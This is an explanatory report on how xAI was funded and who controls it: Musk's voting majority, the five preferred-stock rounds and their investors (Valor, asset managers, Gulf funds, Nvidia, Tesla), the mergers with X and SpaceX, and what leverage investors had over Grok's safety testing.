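# xAI's investors, Elon Musk's control, and the mergers with X and SpaceX

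## The companies and the ordinary powers of investors

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. It develops the Grok family of AI models, and since February 2026 it has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company. Many large investors paid for xAI, among them investment funds, other companies that Musk runs and a Saudi state-backed firm. One man holds the votes. Shortly before SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Musk would have roughly 82.4% of the voting power afterwards, enough to elect or remove a majority of the board on his own. An investor that wanted xAI to test a model for longer, or to hold one back, would therefore have to persuade him, unless it had bargained for some special right beforehand or xAI badly needed its money.

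### The companies

The name xAI covers more than one legal entity. X.AI Corp. began operations in March 2023, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus SpaceX filed with the US securities regulator before its listing. Two years later, a parent company, X.AI Holdings Corp., took ownership of both X.AI Corp. and the social network X. By July 2026, the business had a newer brand name, SpaceXAI, which Constantin (2026) uses in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*.

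X was called Twitter when Musk bought it in October 2022. It gives xAI a place to offer Grok to the public and a supply of new text, which SpaceX puts at about 350 million posts a day.

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and is its chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. The company launches rockets, runs the Starlink satellite internet service and now owns xAI and X, whose results it reports together as its "AI segment". Its June 2026 share sale was the biggest in US history at the time, according to The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026).

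Musk is chief executive and a director of Tesla, the electric car maker, but he owned only about 20% of its shares in November 2025. At the other three companies, he held a majority of the votes in every year from 2023 to 2025, according to the notes to SpaceX's accounts. Tesla invested in xAI and may soon merge with xAI's owner, SpaceX. Both companies have set up special committees of directors who have no stake in the deal to negotiate or judge it for their company. Musk stays out of the discussions, as Gerut (2026) reported in October in *Elon Musk says Tesla and SpaceX are weighing a $3.5 trillion merger*. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the end of September, lists the possible merger among the company's uncertainties, including whether the two sides will reach an agreement.

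The table lists the main events. SpaceX's prospectus gives the dates of xAI's start, its first model and the two mergers. Details of the private investments come from TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO*, the filing dates from Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, and the share price from SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Information on the Tesla talks comes from Sinkewicz's *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'* (2026) and The News International's *SpaceX and Tesla advance talks on record $3.5 trillion merger* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report.

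| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | X.AI Corp. begins operations | SpaceX |
| November 2023 | xAI launches Grok-1, its first model | SpaceX |
| 28 March 2025 | xAI acquires X | SpaceX |
| July 2025 | SpaceX commits to invest in xAI | TaxProf Blog |
| January 2026 | Tesla and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, commit money to xAI | TaxProf Blog |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX acquires xAI, and X with it | SpaceX |
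| 1 April 2026 | SpaceX files confidentially for a share offering | Axios |
| 20 May 2026 | SpaceX makes the filing public | Axios |
| 11 June 2026 | SpaceX prices its shares at $135, with Nasdaq trading due to start the next day | SpaceX |
| 20 October 2026 | Musk says that SpaceX and Tesla have formed special committees to explore a merger | Sinkewicz |
| 24 November 2026 | Five directors, three for Tesla and two for SpaceX, are negotiating terms | The News International |

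So in early December 2026 xAI is one business inside a listed company, and that company may itself be about to change shape.

### Owning a company and controlling it

Economic ownership is the portion of a company's value that belongs to a holder. Voting control is the power to decide shareholder votes, above all on who sits on the board. If every share carries one vote, a shareholder's portion of the votes matches their portion of the value. The two can differ if the company issues two classes of shares with different voting rights.

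A hypothetical company, Larch, has 1,000 shares worth $1 million each. Outside investors hold 800 Class A shares, with one vote each, and the founder holds 200 Class B shares, with ten votes each. If someone bought Larch for $1 billion, the investors would receive $800 million and the founder $200 million. In a shareholder vote, though, the investors would have 800 votes and the founder 2,000.

Now suppose Larch needs cash and sells 400 new Class A shares for $400 million.

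| | Investors' share of value | Founder's share of value | Investors' share of votes | Founder's share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new round | 80% | 20% | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| After the new round | 85.7% | 14.3% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The investors have put in another $400 million and still cannot outvote the founder. If a founder owns a fraction *f* of all the shares, and each of those shares carries ten votes while everyone else's carry one, the founder's share of the votes is 10*f* / (1 + 9*f*). This is more than half when *f* is greater than 1/11. A founder with a little over 9% of such a company can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined, and so can sell a lot of shares to raise money without giving up control.

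SpaceX uses the same ratio of one vote to ten. Based on SpaceX's share counts for 15 October 2026, Class B shares made up about 39% of all shares and carried about 87% of the votes. xAI had a similar arrangement before SpaceX bought it. Its first series of preferred stock carried ten votes a share, and every later series carried one vote for each ordinary share it could be converted into.

Preferred stock gives investors a better claim on money than ordinary shares do, but no better claim on decisions such as which model to release. Its holders are paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or fails. According to SpaceX's prospectus, holders of xAI's preferred stock would receive on a sale either their original purchase price plus any declared but unpaid dividends, or what they would get by converting to ordinary shares, whichever was more. Suppose an investor paid $100 million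 for preferred stock that converts into a tenth of a company with no debts or other preferred holders. If the company sells for $500 million, the investor takes back the $100 million, because converting would bring only $50 million. If it sells for $5 billion, the investor converts and takes $500 million.

### What investors usually bargain for

Investors in start-ups know that founders tend to keep control, so they negotiate rights that do not depend on winning a shareholder vote, usually including board seats, vetoes over certain decisions and rights to information. They can also stay out of the next funding round, which needs no contract. Preferred stock in start-ups typically carries some voting rights, at least in some circumstances, but according to TaxProf Blog, certain instruments carry no present right to vote.

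A board seat gets an investor closest to the decision. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest commitments. A director nominated by an investor could ask management to present safety test results before a launch, or propose a standing rule that any model above some level of capability needs the board's approval before release. The rule would need the support of other directors, and a founder whose votes fill most of the seats can replace a director who sides with the investor. Directors owe their duties to the company, not to the fund that nominated them, so they can properly argue that a release would expose the company to lawsuits but have much less reason to argue that it would embarrass the fund. Some investors get only an observer's seat, which lets them attend without voting. Randy Glein of the venture capital firm DFJ Growth was an observer on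 SpaceX's board from 2009 until he became a full director in February 2026.

Investors' vetoes tend to cover events that threaten the value of their shares, such as a sale of the company, new shares that rank ahead of the existing ones, changes to the company's charter, or heavy borrowing. An investor and a founder could add the release of an AI model to that list, but it would be an unusual term. More plausibly, if xAI had needed investors' consent to issue new shares, those investors could have asked for a written commitment to outside testing in return. A veto only lets an investor block something, so an investor can use it to get a company to run a test only by offering consent in exchange.

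Vetoes also commonly belong to a class of shareholders, who exercise them by majority. SpaceX bought xAI without consulting all the investors in the two companies, according to TaxProf Blog. This is good evidence that xAI's investors did not each hold a veto over a sale, but a few of the largest holders may still have had to consent on behalf of the rest.

Information rights typically entitle an investor to regular accounts and a budget, and sometimes to inspect the company's books. They matter for safety mainly because an investor cannot object to a skipped test without knowing about it. But the standard rights cover finances, so an investor with full access to xAI's quarterly figures might learn nothing about how Grok behaved in testing unless it had specifically asked for those results. The information also usually comes with a duty of confidence, so an investor that found something alarming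 could raise it with management or decline to invest again, but could not freely publish it.

The remaining power investors have is to refuse to fund the next round. This works however many votes a founder holds, because he still needs money for chips. It also gave investors real leverage over xAI. According to SpaceX, the AI segment, which includes X, took in $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025, lost $6.4 billion from operations, and spent another $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings. A business in that position has to keep going back to investors or lenders. Those who put money in could have made further funding conditional on, for example, publishing test results before each launch.

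An investor that refuses to join a funding round achieves little if another is waiting to take its place. Its percentage stake also shrinks when others buy the new shares, and if the round fails, the shares it already holds may lose much of their value. The threat to refuse is strongest just before a round closes and fades once the money has arrived. This threat was probably the best leverage xAI's backers had up to February 2026, but it is weaker now. SpaceX reported $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, so no single former backer of xAI can threaten to leave the AI business short of money by refusing to invest.

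The investors' private agreements have also lost much of their force. SpaceX expected to have no preferred stock outstanding once its public offering closed, so investors lost their priority in payouts too. Those who kept their SpaceX shares now hold ordinary stock in a listed company, with the rights that its charter and Texas law give them.

### What is public about the contracts

A private American company does not have to publish its agreements with investors. It files a charter with the state where it is incorporated, and the charter usually sets out the classes of shares and their voting rights. When it sells shares privately, it normally sends the Securities and Exchange Commission a short notice stating the amount. Side agreements, which often grant board seats and information rights, can stay confidential.

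Outsiders struggled to establish much more basic facts about xAI. Before SpaceX published its prospectus, TaxProf Blog relied on press reports and Nevada company filings, and called everything known about the structure of the takeover "necessarily indirect or speculative". It could not establish which xAI entity had issued shares in return for SpaceX's 2025 investment, but considered it reasonable to assume that the parent company had.

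SpaceX's listing made a good deal of information public. In the notes to its accounts, SpaceX gives the votes, dividends, conversion terms and payout order of xAI's preferred stock. The same passage describes one collective power, which lets holders with a large enough share of the preferred votes agree in writing to convert all the preferred stock into ordinary stock. That passage does not give the percentage required or mention board seats, vetoes or access to information. SpaceX also does not provide separate accounts for xAI and X.

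The prospectus also summarises an investors' rights agreement from August 2020, whose parties include Google, DFJ Growth, the investment firm Valor and entities affiliated with Musk. This is SpaceX's own agreement and predates xAI by almost three years. The rights in the summary all concern selling shares. For instance, starting six months after the first offering, holders of a majority of the shares covered can ask SpaceX to register shares for public sale if the sale would raise more than $250 million. An investor could use that right to sell its stake, but not to delay a model.

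xAI's investors may have had stronger rights than these. Musk had a majority of the votes, so any power to overrule him would have had to come from a contract, and outsiders have mostly not seen the contracts. Any claim about whether an investor could block a Grok release needs a document to support it.

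## Who bought shares in xAI

xAI sold preferred stock in five rounds between late 2023 and early 2026. Buyers other than Musk's own companies paid about $37.5 billion in all, roughly half of it in the last round. Some of them had already backed Musk at Twitter or SpaceX. Others were large American asset managers or investors from the Gulf, several of them state-owned. Chip suppliers and Musk's other companies bought in too.

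### The five rounds

Start-ups name their funding rounds by letter. A round's valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Some people quote it before adding the new money and others after, which explains some of the conflicting figures for xAI.

The share prices in the table come from SpaceX's amended prospectus (*S-1/A*), which lists every series of xAI's preferred stock. Fortune (2023) reported the first raise and Fortune (2024) the second. xAI (2024) named the investors in the December 2024 round, and China Daily (2024) gave the valuation. Details of the last round come from StorageNewsletter's *xAI Raises $20B Series E* (2026), an edited copy of xAI's press release, and from The Decoder, which said the valuation had probably passed the $230 billion first proposed.

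| Round | Date | Amount | Price per share | Valuation | Investors named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series A | Late 2023 | $1 billion, a quarter of it in shares held by X | $1.00 | Unknown | X |
| Series B | May 2024 | $6 billion announced, $7.0 billion in SpaceX's accounts | $11.97 | $18 billion before the new money | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Fidelity, Valor, Vy Capital, Prince Alwaleed, Kingdom Holding |
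| Series C | December 2024 | $6 billion | $21.65 | $45 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, BlackRock, Fidelity, Kingdom Holding, Lightspeed, MGX, Morgan Stanley, Oman Investment Authority, Qatar Investment Authority, Sequoia, Valor, Vy Capital, Nvidia, AMD |
| Series D | Mid-2025 | $6.4 billion | $36.56 | Unknown | SpaceX |
| Series E | Announced 6 January 2026 | $20 billion | $75.46 | Probably above $230 billion | Valor, StepStone, Fidelity, Qatar Investment Authority, MGX, Baron, Nvidia, Cisco; Humain and Tesla separately |

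xAI notified the Securities and Exchange Commission of the first raise on 5 December 2023, without naming the investors. It wanted $1 billion and had received $134.7 million, with a firm agreement for the full sum, according to AFP's *Musk's AI startup seeks to raise $1 bn* (2023). A month earlier, Musk had said that equity investors in X would own 25% of xAI. They seem to have received this stake indirectly. X itself held 250 million of the 1 billion Series A shares, so the people who had paid for Twitter owned part of a company that owned part of xAI.

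X's 250 million shares were a quarter of the first series, but they may have been a smaller fraction of the company. Musk put xAI's value at $18 billion just before the Series B, which at $11.97 a share implies about 1.5 billion shares. X would have held about 17% of those, unless it also held ordinary stock.

xAI announced $6 billion for the Series B, but by the end of 2024 it had issued 585 million Series B shares, worth $7.0 billion at the round's price. The simplest explanation is that it kept selling at that price after the announcement.

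Some reports put xAI's valuation in the Series C at $45 billion and others at about $50 billion. Both are probably right, because the lower figure leaves out the new money and the higher one includes it. Adding the Series B shares to the earlier 1.5 billion gives about 2.1 billion shares. At $21.65 each, that values the company at $45 billion before the new money and $51 billion after it.

SpaceX bought about $2 billion of the Series D, and other buyers paid the remaining $4.4 billion. xAI had issued no Series D shares by the end of March 2025, so the round came after it acquired X. In mid-July, Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla Shareholders Will Vote on xAI Investment* (2025) relayed a report of SpaceX's commitment.

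xAI could be choosy about whose money it took. Only investors who had backed earlier rounds could join the Series C, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Teslarati, which named Fidelity, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, Prince Alwaleed, the Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison and the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey among those admitted. Several names on xAI's own Series C list, including BlackRock and the Qatar Investment Authority, do not appear among the published Series B investors. They may have bought earlier without publicity, or xAI may have applied the rule loosely. Either way, a fund that quarrelled with Musk over a model release had reason to fear losing its place in the next round, when the price might have doubled.

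### What the Series E figures leave out

xAI did not say how much each Series E investor had paid, or how much of the $20 billion was debt and how much equity, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) pointed out. Lenders get their money back with interest and receive no shares, while new shareholders dilute the existing ones. If xAI was worth $230 billion before the round, $20 billion of new shares would have given the buyers 8% of the company. If half the money had been debt, they would have received about 4%. In January 2026 outsiders could not tell which was closer.

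SpaceX's later accounts indicate that the Series E round was almost entirely equity. By the end of 2025, xAI had sold $13.5 billion of Series E stock. In the first quarter of 2026, investors bought another 78 million preferred shares for $5.87 billion. SpaceX does not label those shares by series, but they cost about $75 each, which matches the Series E price. The two sums total $19.4 billion. That excludes Tesla's $2 billion, because its purchase closed after SpaceX took over xAI and Tesla received SpaceX shares instead.

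Humain and Tesla disclosed how much they invested, but most of the other amounts are still not public. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what percentage of xAI each of the other investors held, what portion of the round came from Gulf governments, or which investors the round depended on. If one fund supplied $8 billion of the $20 billion, xAI would have had to consider its conditions, whereas xAI could have done without any one of twenty funds supplying $1 billion each.

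SpaceX's prospectus must list every shareholder the company knows to hold more than 5% of any class of voting stock. On 1 May 2026, the only shareholders listed above that threshold were Musk and Antonio Gracias, the founder of Valor. Each of xAI's other investors therefore held less than about 350 million Class A shares, or roughly 0.55% of the votes. Their percentage stakes in xAI before February 2026 could have been much larger. xAI was the smaller partner in the merger, so a fund could have owned up to about 15% of it and still been under the 5% threshold afterwards.

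### What the shares gave their owners

According to SpaceX, xAI's Series B, C, D and E preferred shares had the same terms apart from price. Holders would receive a dividend of about 5% a year if the board declared one. The board had not done so by the end of 2025, so buyers could make a return only by selling their shares later at a higher price.

Early investors in xAI made large gains. Each preferred share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share in the takeover, and SpaceX then split its stock five for one. At the June 2026 offering price of $135, an original xAI share was worth about $97. That was eight times what Series B investors had paid two years earlier, and 28% more than Series E investors had paid about six months earlier.

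Each Series A share carried ten votes, so the votes were distributed very differently from the money invested. At the end of 2025, Series A holders other than X had 7.5 billion votes on stock that had cost $750 million. Buyers of the four later series, excluding SpaceX, had paid $30.9 billion and had 1.16 billion votes.

None of the published share terms concerns safety, and Series E buyers had no more say over model releases than Series B buyers. Some large investors were more likely than others to want a private promise from xAI about testing, and they also differed in what they could have offered or threatened to get one.

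### Valor and the other funds close to Musk

Valor Equity Partners, a Chicago investment firm, is on the published investor lists for xAI's Series B, C and E rounds. Gracias, who runs the firm, is a longtime ally of Musk who has backed SpaceX for more than a decade and has also been involved with Tesla, according to Bloomberg's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026). Through funds, he controls about 4% of SpaceX's shares, the second-largest disclosed position, after Musk's, but those shares carry only about 0.8% of the votes.

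The 4% came to 503 million shares in May 2026, worth $68 billion at the offering price. Thirty Valor entities hold them, and Gracias disclaims ownership beyond his own financial interest, since much of the money belongs to Valor's clients. Two of the entities have "AI" or "XAI" in their names and held about 2 million shares between them, but other Valor funds may also have exchanged xAI stock for SpaceX stock. It is therefore hard to say how much of the stake came from xAI, though the larger part probably came from investments in SpaceX.

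Valor also earns money by leasing computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary. The three leases require about $20.2 billion in total payments, and Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX carried $9 billion of debt to Valor from these deals.

Gracias is also a director of SpaceX. Of the eight directors in the prospectus, he is the only one whose firm is on xAI's published lists of investors. SpaceX expected him to join the board committee that recommends new directors and reviews executives' pay, including Musk's. A listed company must normally fill that committee with independent directors, but SpaceX uses the exemption for controlled companies. It describes the other two members as independent, but not Gracias.

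No other outside investor in xAI had this much access. As a director, Gracias can ask for test results, and Musk has reasons to listen to him that long predate xAI. Valor also has a commercial reason to care about some kinds of harm, because a ban on Grok in a large market would hurt it as both a shareholder and a creditor. But Valor's business depends heavily on Musk's goodwill. It has invested in one Musk company after another, and a public fight over a model could keep it out of the next one. If Gracias has ever urged caution, he has probably done it in private. SpaceX's account of its dealings with Valor covers the leases, some small payments for access to X's data and the right to register shares for sale. It includes no condition about safety, although such a condition would not necessarily belong in a list of business transactions.

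The other funds in this group invested in xAI after backing Musk's purchase of Twitter. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI* (2024) reported that Valor, Kingdom Holding, Dubai-based Vy Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia had all supported the $44 billion deal, and counted the first three among Musk's most loyal backers. Vy, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz then took part in both xAI's Series B and its Series C. Sequoia had backed Musk even before the Twitter deal. It first invested in SpaceX at the end of 2019 and owned about 1.5% of the company when it listed, according to Fortune (2026).

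In the months after Musk bought Twitter, the broad consensus was that he had overpaid and had drawn well-known investors into a poor deal, according to Bloomberg's *Twitter Backers’ Patience Repaid With $100 Billion SpaceX Stake* (2026). By May 2026, those investors stood to earn a return of nearly 200%, and their combined stake in SpaceX was worth roughly $100 billion. Andreessen Horowitz was on course for the biggest return in its history.

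This history probably explains much of what these funds wanted from xAI. They owned part of xAI through X before they bought any of its shares directly, so a rise in xAI's price also raised the value of their holdings in X. Refusing to fund xAI would have damaged their investment in X, which they were still trying to rescue. One of them may have asked for safety commitments anyway, but they had an incentive to help xAI grow quickly.

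xAI did not name Vy, Sequoia or Andreessen Horowitz in the Series E. The list ended with "amongst other key partners", so they may have bought more stock without being mentioned. By then they had less reason to, since a Series E share cost more than six times what they had paid in May 2024.

### The asset managers

Fidelity invested in xAI's Series B, C and E rounds. BlackRock and Morgan Stanley invested in the Series C, and Baron and StepStone invested in the Series E. These firms mostly manage other people's savings. Fidelity and Baron run mutual funds, and StepStone invests in private companies for pension funds and other large clients.

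A fund manager of this kind usually wants to own a fast-growing company before it lists, when the price may be lower and competitors may not have access. Fidelity fits that pattern. It bought at $11.97, $21.65 and $75.46, and all three purchases were in profit at SpaceX's offering price. Baron and StepStone appear only in the last and most expensive round, so they may have been betting on a listing or a merger within a year or two.

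These firms were probably freer to say no than xAI's other investors. None depended on Musk for most of its business, and their clients include institutions that sometimes press companies about social harm. Investors press listed companies mainly by voting their shares and by meeting managers who know those votes count. At xAI, these firms had one vote per share and Musk held a majority of the votes, so they had little leverage.

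Refusing to invest would not have achieved much either. xAI raised $20 billion in the Series E, against a target of $15 billion. If Fidelity had held back $1 billion over Grok's safeguards, xAI would still have beaten its target by $4 billion. Several managers would have had to refuse together to make a difference, and others might have replaced them, because money was plentiful in January 2026, the month of the first class action over Grok's sexualised images.

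### Gulf investors

Investors from Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Oman bought shares in xAI. Most were state funds or state-owned companies. The earliest of them on the published lists was Kingdom Holding, a listed Saudi investment company that Prince Alwaleed bin Talal controls and in which Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns a stake, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

#### Kingdom Holding, from Twitter to SpaceX

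Prince Alwaleed and Kingdom invested $130 million in Twitter in 2011, according to MEED, a Middle East business publication. When Musk offered to buy the company in 2022, Alwaleed at first publicly rejected the price, writing that it did not "come close" to Twitter's value, and Musk replied by mocking him. Alwaleed then changed his mind and kept his shares when Musk took over instead of taking cash, according to Gulf Times' *Saudi Prince Alwaleed sees wealth soar as SpaceX bet pays off*. This made him and Kingdom together the second-largest shareholder in X, with 4%.

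Kingdom then invested $400 million in xAI's Series B and another $400 million in its Series C, and said it had become the second-largest investor in both X and xAI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia’s Kingdom Holding Buys $400 Million Stake in xAI*. EnterpriseAM noted that Kingdom told the Saudi stock exchange how much it had paid in the Series C but not what percentage of xAI it had received. Kingdom's $800 million was about 6% of what xAI raised in the two rounds.

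The two mergers turned all these holdings into SpaceX stock. According to Arab News' *Kingdom Holding’s SpaceX stake jumps nearly 53% to $6.8bn after IPO*, Kingdom owned 0.34% of the company after the listing. It held 42.4 million Class A shares, which were worth $6.83 billion at the first day's closing price. Alwaleed personally held about another 0.29%.

Kingdom Holding Company and the prince hold roughly 79 million SpaceX shares between them. Their two purchases of xAI stock would have become about 37 million of these, or nearly half. If they kept everything they bought, the $800 million they added in 2024 contributed about as much to this holding as their whole Twitter stake. Kingdom Holding Company (2026) emphasized the Twitter investment, describing the listing as a milestone for a long-term investment in Musk's companies that began in 2011.

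Kingdom also benefited from xAI's rising valuation well before it could sell any shares. Kingdom Holding Company's *2025 Earnings Release* (2026) reported that its investments gained 18 billion riyals ($4.8 billion) in value in 2025. The company attributed this mainly to the new valuation of xAI and SpaceX after the latest funding round, along with strong stock markets. Because Kingdom is itself a listed company, each new round at a higher price improved the accounts it showed its shareholders, which gave it a direct interest in the next round closing on time.

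Kingdom's SpaceX shares carry less than 0.1% of the votes. When a company's largest investor has a majority, being the second-largest mostly brings prestige and access.

#### Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Oman

The Qatar Investment Authority (Qatar's sovereign wealth fund) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI) joined both the Series C and the Series E. The Oman Investment Authority appears only in the Series C. xAI did not publish what any of them paid.

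State funds like these may want more than profit, such as early access to technology, data centres in their own countries, or good relations with a businessman who has influence in Washington. They also have very large amounts to invest, which could make them the hardest investors for xAI to replace. xAI withheld the figures needed to tell whether Qatar or Abu Dhabi was that important to the Series E.

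#### Humain

Humain, a Saudi company owned by the Public Investment Fund, builds data centres and sells AI services. It bought $3 billion of xAI's Series E stock shortly before SpaceX acquired xAI. In its announcement, Humain called itself a "significant minority shareholder" and said its xAI stock had been converted into SpaceX shares.

SpaceX's takeover valued xAI at $250 billion, so Humain's $3 billion investment equaled a little over 1% of the company's value. If Humain bought at the Series E price, it would have received about 28 million SpaceX shares after the split, about two-thirds as many as Kingdom holds. Humain paid nearly four times what Kingdom had put into the two 2024 rounds because it invested much later, at a higher share price.

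Before Humain had any shares in xAI, the two companies agreed in November 2025 to develop more than 500 megawatts of data centre capacity together in Saudi Arabia and to deploy Grok in the country, according to Converge Digest. For comparison, the largest AI data centres operating in 2026 use around a gigawatt. Saudi Arabia has made AI a chief focus of its effort to depend less on oil, so the data centres and access to Grok may have mattered to Humain at least as much as the return on its shares.

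The data centre partnership may also give Humain more influence than its shares do. SpaceX can ignore a shareholder with a 0.2% stake, but xAI needs a local partner's cooperation on power, buildings and permits throughout the project. Humain could use that position to ask for outside testing of Grok before Saudi services use it. It could also ask xAI to change what Grok tells users about the Saudi government, which would not make the model safer. The terms Humain publicised were about money and computing capacity.

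## Investors that also do business with xAI

Humain was one of several strategic investors in xAI, meaning shareholders that also sell to, buy from or work with the company. Others included the chip makers Nvidia and AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco, which supply the kind of hardware used in xAI's data centres. SpaceX and Tesla, both run by Musk, were also strategic investors. Such an investor can gain from the business relationship even if the shares do badly, so its view of a delayed model may depend more on its orders than on xAI's share price.

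### How Nvidia's money can come back to it

Nvidia, a shareholder since the December 2024 round, makes the processors that xAI uses to train and run Grok. In October 2025 it planned to invest up to $2 billion more, according to *Nvidia to invest in Musk’s xAI as part of US$20bil funding* (2025), a Bloomberg story carried by Free Malaysia Today. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed to CNBC that the company was taking part, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Invests in xAI and Is Surprised by AMD/OpenAI Pact*. xAI did not publish what each Series E investor paid, so the amount Nvidia invested is unconfirmed.

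If Nvidia did invest the full sum, the money could have moved like this:

1. Nvidia pays $2 billion for new xAI shares.
2. xAI, or a separate company that owns chips and leases them to xAI, spends $2 billion on Nvidia processors.
3. Nvidia has its cash back and reports $2 billion of sales.
4. xAI has the use of the chips, and Nvidia still has the shares.

This is usually called circular financing. heise's *Nvidia is reportedly investing two billion US dollars in xAI* described the effect as a discount of about $2 billion on the chips xAI buys, which Nvidia could easily afford with a gross margin of 72.4%. At that margin, chips that sell for $2 billion cost Nvidia about $550 million to make.

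Nvidia received shares for its money, so xAI got a discount on the chips only if those shares were worth less than Nvidia paid. The arrangement helped Nvidia most if xAI could not otherwise have afforded the chips. In that case, Nvidia spent $550 million making them and ended up with $2 billion of stock. If xAI would have bought the same chips anyway, Nvidia exchanged $2 billion of cash for $2 billion of shares.

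The main objection to circular financing is that outsiders can't tell which of these is closer to the truth. A supplier's sales figures normally show how much its customers are willing and able to spend, but they are a less reliable guide when the supplier has provided some of the money. The supplier also takes on more risk, because it loses both its investment and future orders if the customer fails.

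Nvidia's $2 billion was useful to xAI but not decisive. The company was burning through about $1 billion a month in 2025, according to the same Bloomberg story. It was spending much faster by early 2026, when it accounted for 76% of SpaceX's $10.1 billion in first-quarter capital spending, according to Invezz's *Inside SpaceX's IPO filing*. At that rate, $2 billion would have lasted a little over three weeks.

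### Why a supplier favours fast expansion

Nvidia makes money on the chips it sells to xAI, whether or not Grok ever makes money. If xAI postponed a larger model and the data centre to train it, Nvidia would sell the chips for them later or not at all. The October deal centred on buying Nvidia chips for Colossus 2, xAI's largest data centre site. Converge Digest, citing Bloomberg, said the deal gave Nvidia guaranteed demand for its processors as well as a stake in xAI.

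In September 2025 Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told a Goldman Sachs conference that the company's priority for its cash was helping other companies use AI sooner. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told CNBC his only regret about xAI was "that I didn't give him [Musk] more money", as quoted in Business Chief's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang on his one Regret in Business*.

Nvidia's chip sales to xAI give it a reason to oppose some safety measures, but not all. Testing a finished model for another month would hardly change xAI's chip orders, and the tests need computing power. A serious accident could also lead governments to restrict AI development, which would hurt Nvidia's sales to all its customers. Nvidia has more reason to oppose a pause on building larger models until xAI can control them, because such a pause could cost Nvidia billions of dollars in orders.

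Nvidia has much more influence over xAI as a supplier than as a shareholder. A $2 billion investment at the Series E price would have become about 19 million SpaceX shares, with roughly 0.03% of the votes. But xAI needs large deliveries of chips on time, and Nvidia could in principle favour customers that meet some safety standard. Nvidia would lose sales by doing so, and xAI could turn to AMD, another of its shareholders.

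Cisco's position is similar. Its investment arm was the other strategic investor in the Series E, according to Bloomberg, and the company makes the switches and other equipment that connect servers, which data centres need in large numbers. Networking normally takes up less of a data centre's budget than processors do, so Cisco probably had less to gain from each expansion than Nvidia, and less bargaining power.

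### SpaceX's investment in 2025

SpaceX put roughly $2 billion into xAI's Series D and received about 55 million shares. At the Series E price a few months later, those shares were worth $4.1 billion, a paper gain for SpaceX's other shareholders.

SpaceX's other shareholders had little say in its investment in xAI, because Musk held a majority of the votes at both companies. The investment gave people who had bought into a rocket and satellite business an indirect stake in an AI start-up with heavy losses, months before the two companies merged.

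In a deal like this, the person in charge of the buyer may gain from overpaying. Suppose Musk owns 20% of a company that pays $2 billion for shares worth $1.5 billion, and he owns half of the company selling them. The buyer's shareholders lose $500 million, including $100 million for Musk. The seller's shareholders gain $500 million, including $250 million for Musk. He ends up $150 million better off, and the buyer's other shareholders lose $400 million. These numbers are invented, but the incentive exists whenever someone owns a larger fraction of the seller than of the buyer.

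### Tesla's shareholders vote

An investment from Tesla was harder for Musk to arrange, because other people hold most of its votes. On 6 November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted at the annual meeting on a shareholder's proposal that the board authorise an investment in xAI, in an amount and form the board would choose. PRI's *Board Authorization of an Investment in xAI at Tesla Motors*, an entry in a database of shareholder resolutions, gives the text. The proposer argued that the two companies would benefit from working together and pointed out that Tesla already offered Grok in its cars.

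The proposal was advisory, and Tesla's board made no recommendation on it. Glass Lewis (2025), which advises large investors on how to vote, recommended voting against it, arguing that shareholders should not decide the question.

The proposal for Tesla to invest in xAI received more votes for than against, but it failed because Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Shareholders Didn't Approve of Investment in Musk's xAI* (2025). It drew more than twice as many abstentions as any other proposal that year.

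| | Votes | Share, counting abstentions | Share, leaving them out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For | 1.06 billion | 43.3% | 53.6% |
| Against | 916.3 million | 37.4% | 46.4% |
| Abstained | 473 million | 19.3% | – |

This result is hard to interpret. Some investors may have followed Glass Lewis and voted no because they wanted the board to decide, so they would not have objected when it later did. The totals also don't show how Musk voted, and his trust held 413 million Tesla shares at the end of 2025. If he voted them all in favour, the other shareholders opposed the idea by about 916 million votes to 650 million. If he abstained, they supported it by 1.06 billion to 916 million, and hardly any of them abstained.

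### Tesla invests anyway

On 16 January 2026, ten weeks after the meeting, Tesla agreed to buy about $2 billion of xAI's Series E stock. *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI* (Mathews, 2026) reported that Tesla told its shareholders on 28 January, when it also announced the end of Model S and Model X production. The board had not asked for a new vote, although shareholders had just declined to endorse the investment. The proposal they voted on would not have bound the board even if it had passed.

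Tesla gave a commercial reason for investing in xAI. Under its current business plan, Master Plan Part IV, Tesla builds products that use AI in the physical world, such as robots and self-driving cars, while xAI develops digital products such as Grok. The two companies signed a framework agreement on working together at the time of the investment. Tesla told shareholders the aim was to improve its ability to develop and deploy AI products "into the physical world at scale", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Invests $2 Billion in Musk’s xAI* (2026). In a defence quoted by Capacity, Musk said that if xAI could speed up Tesla's progress, "then why should we not do that?"

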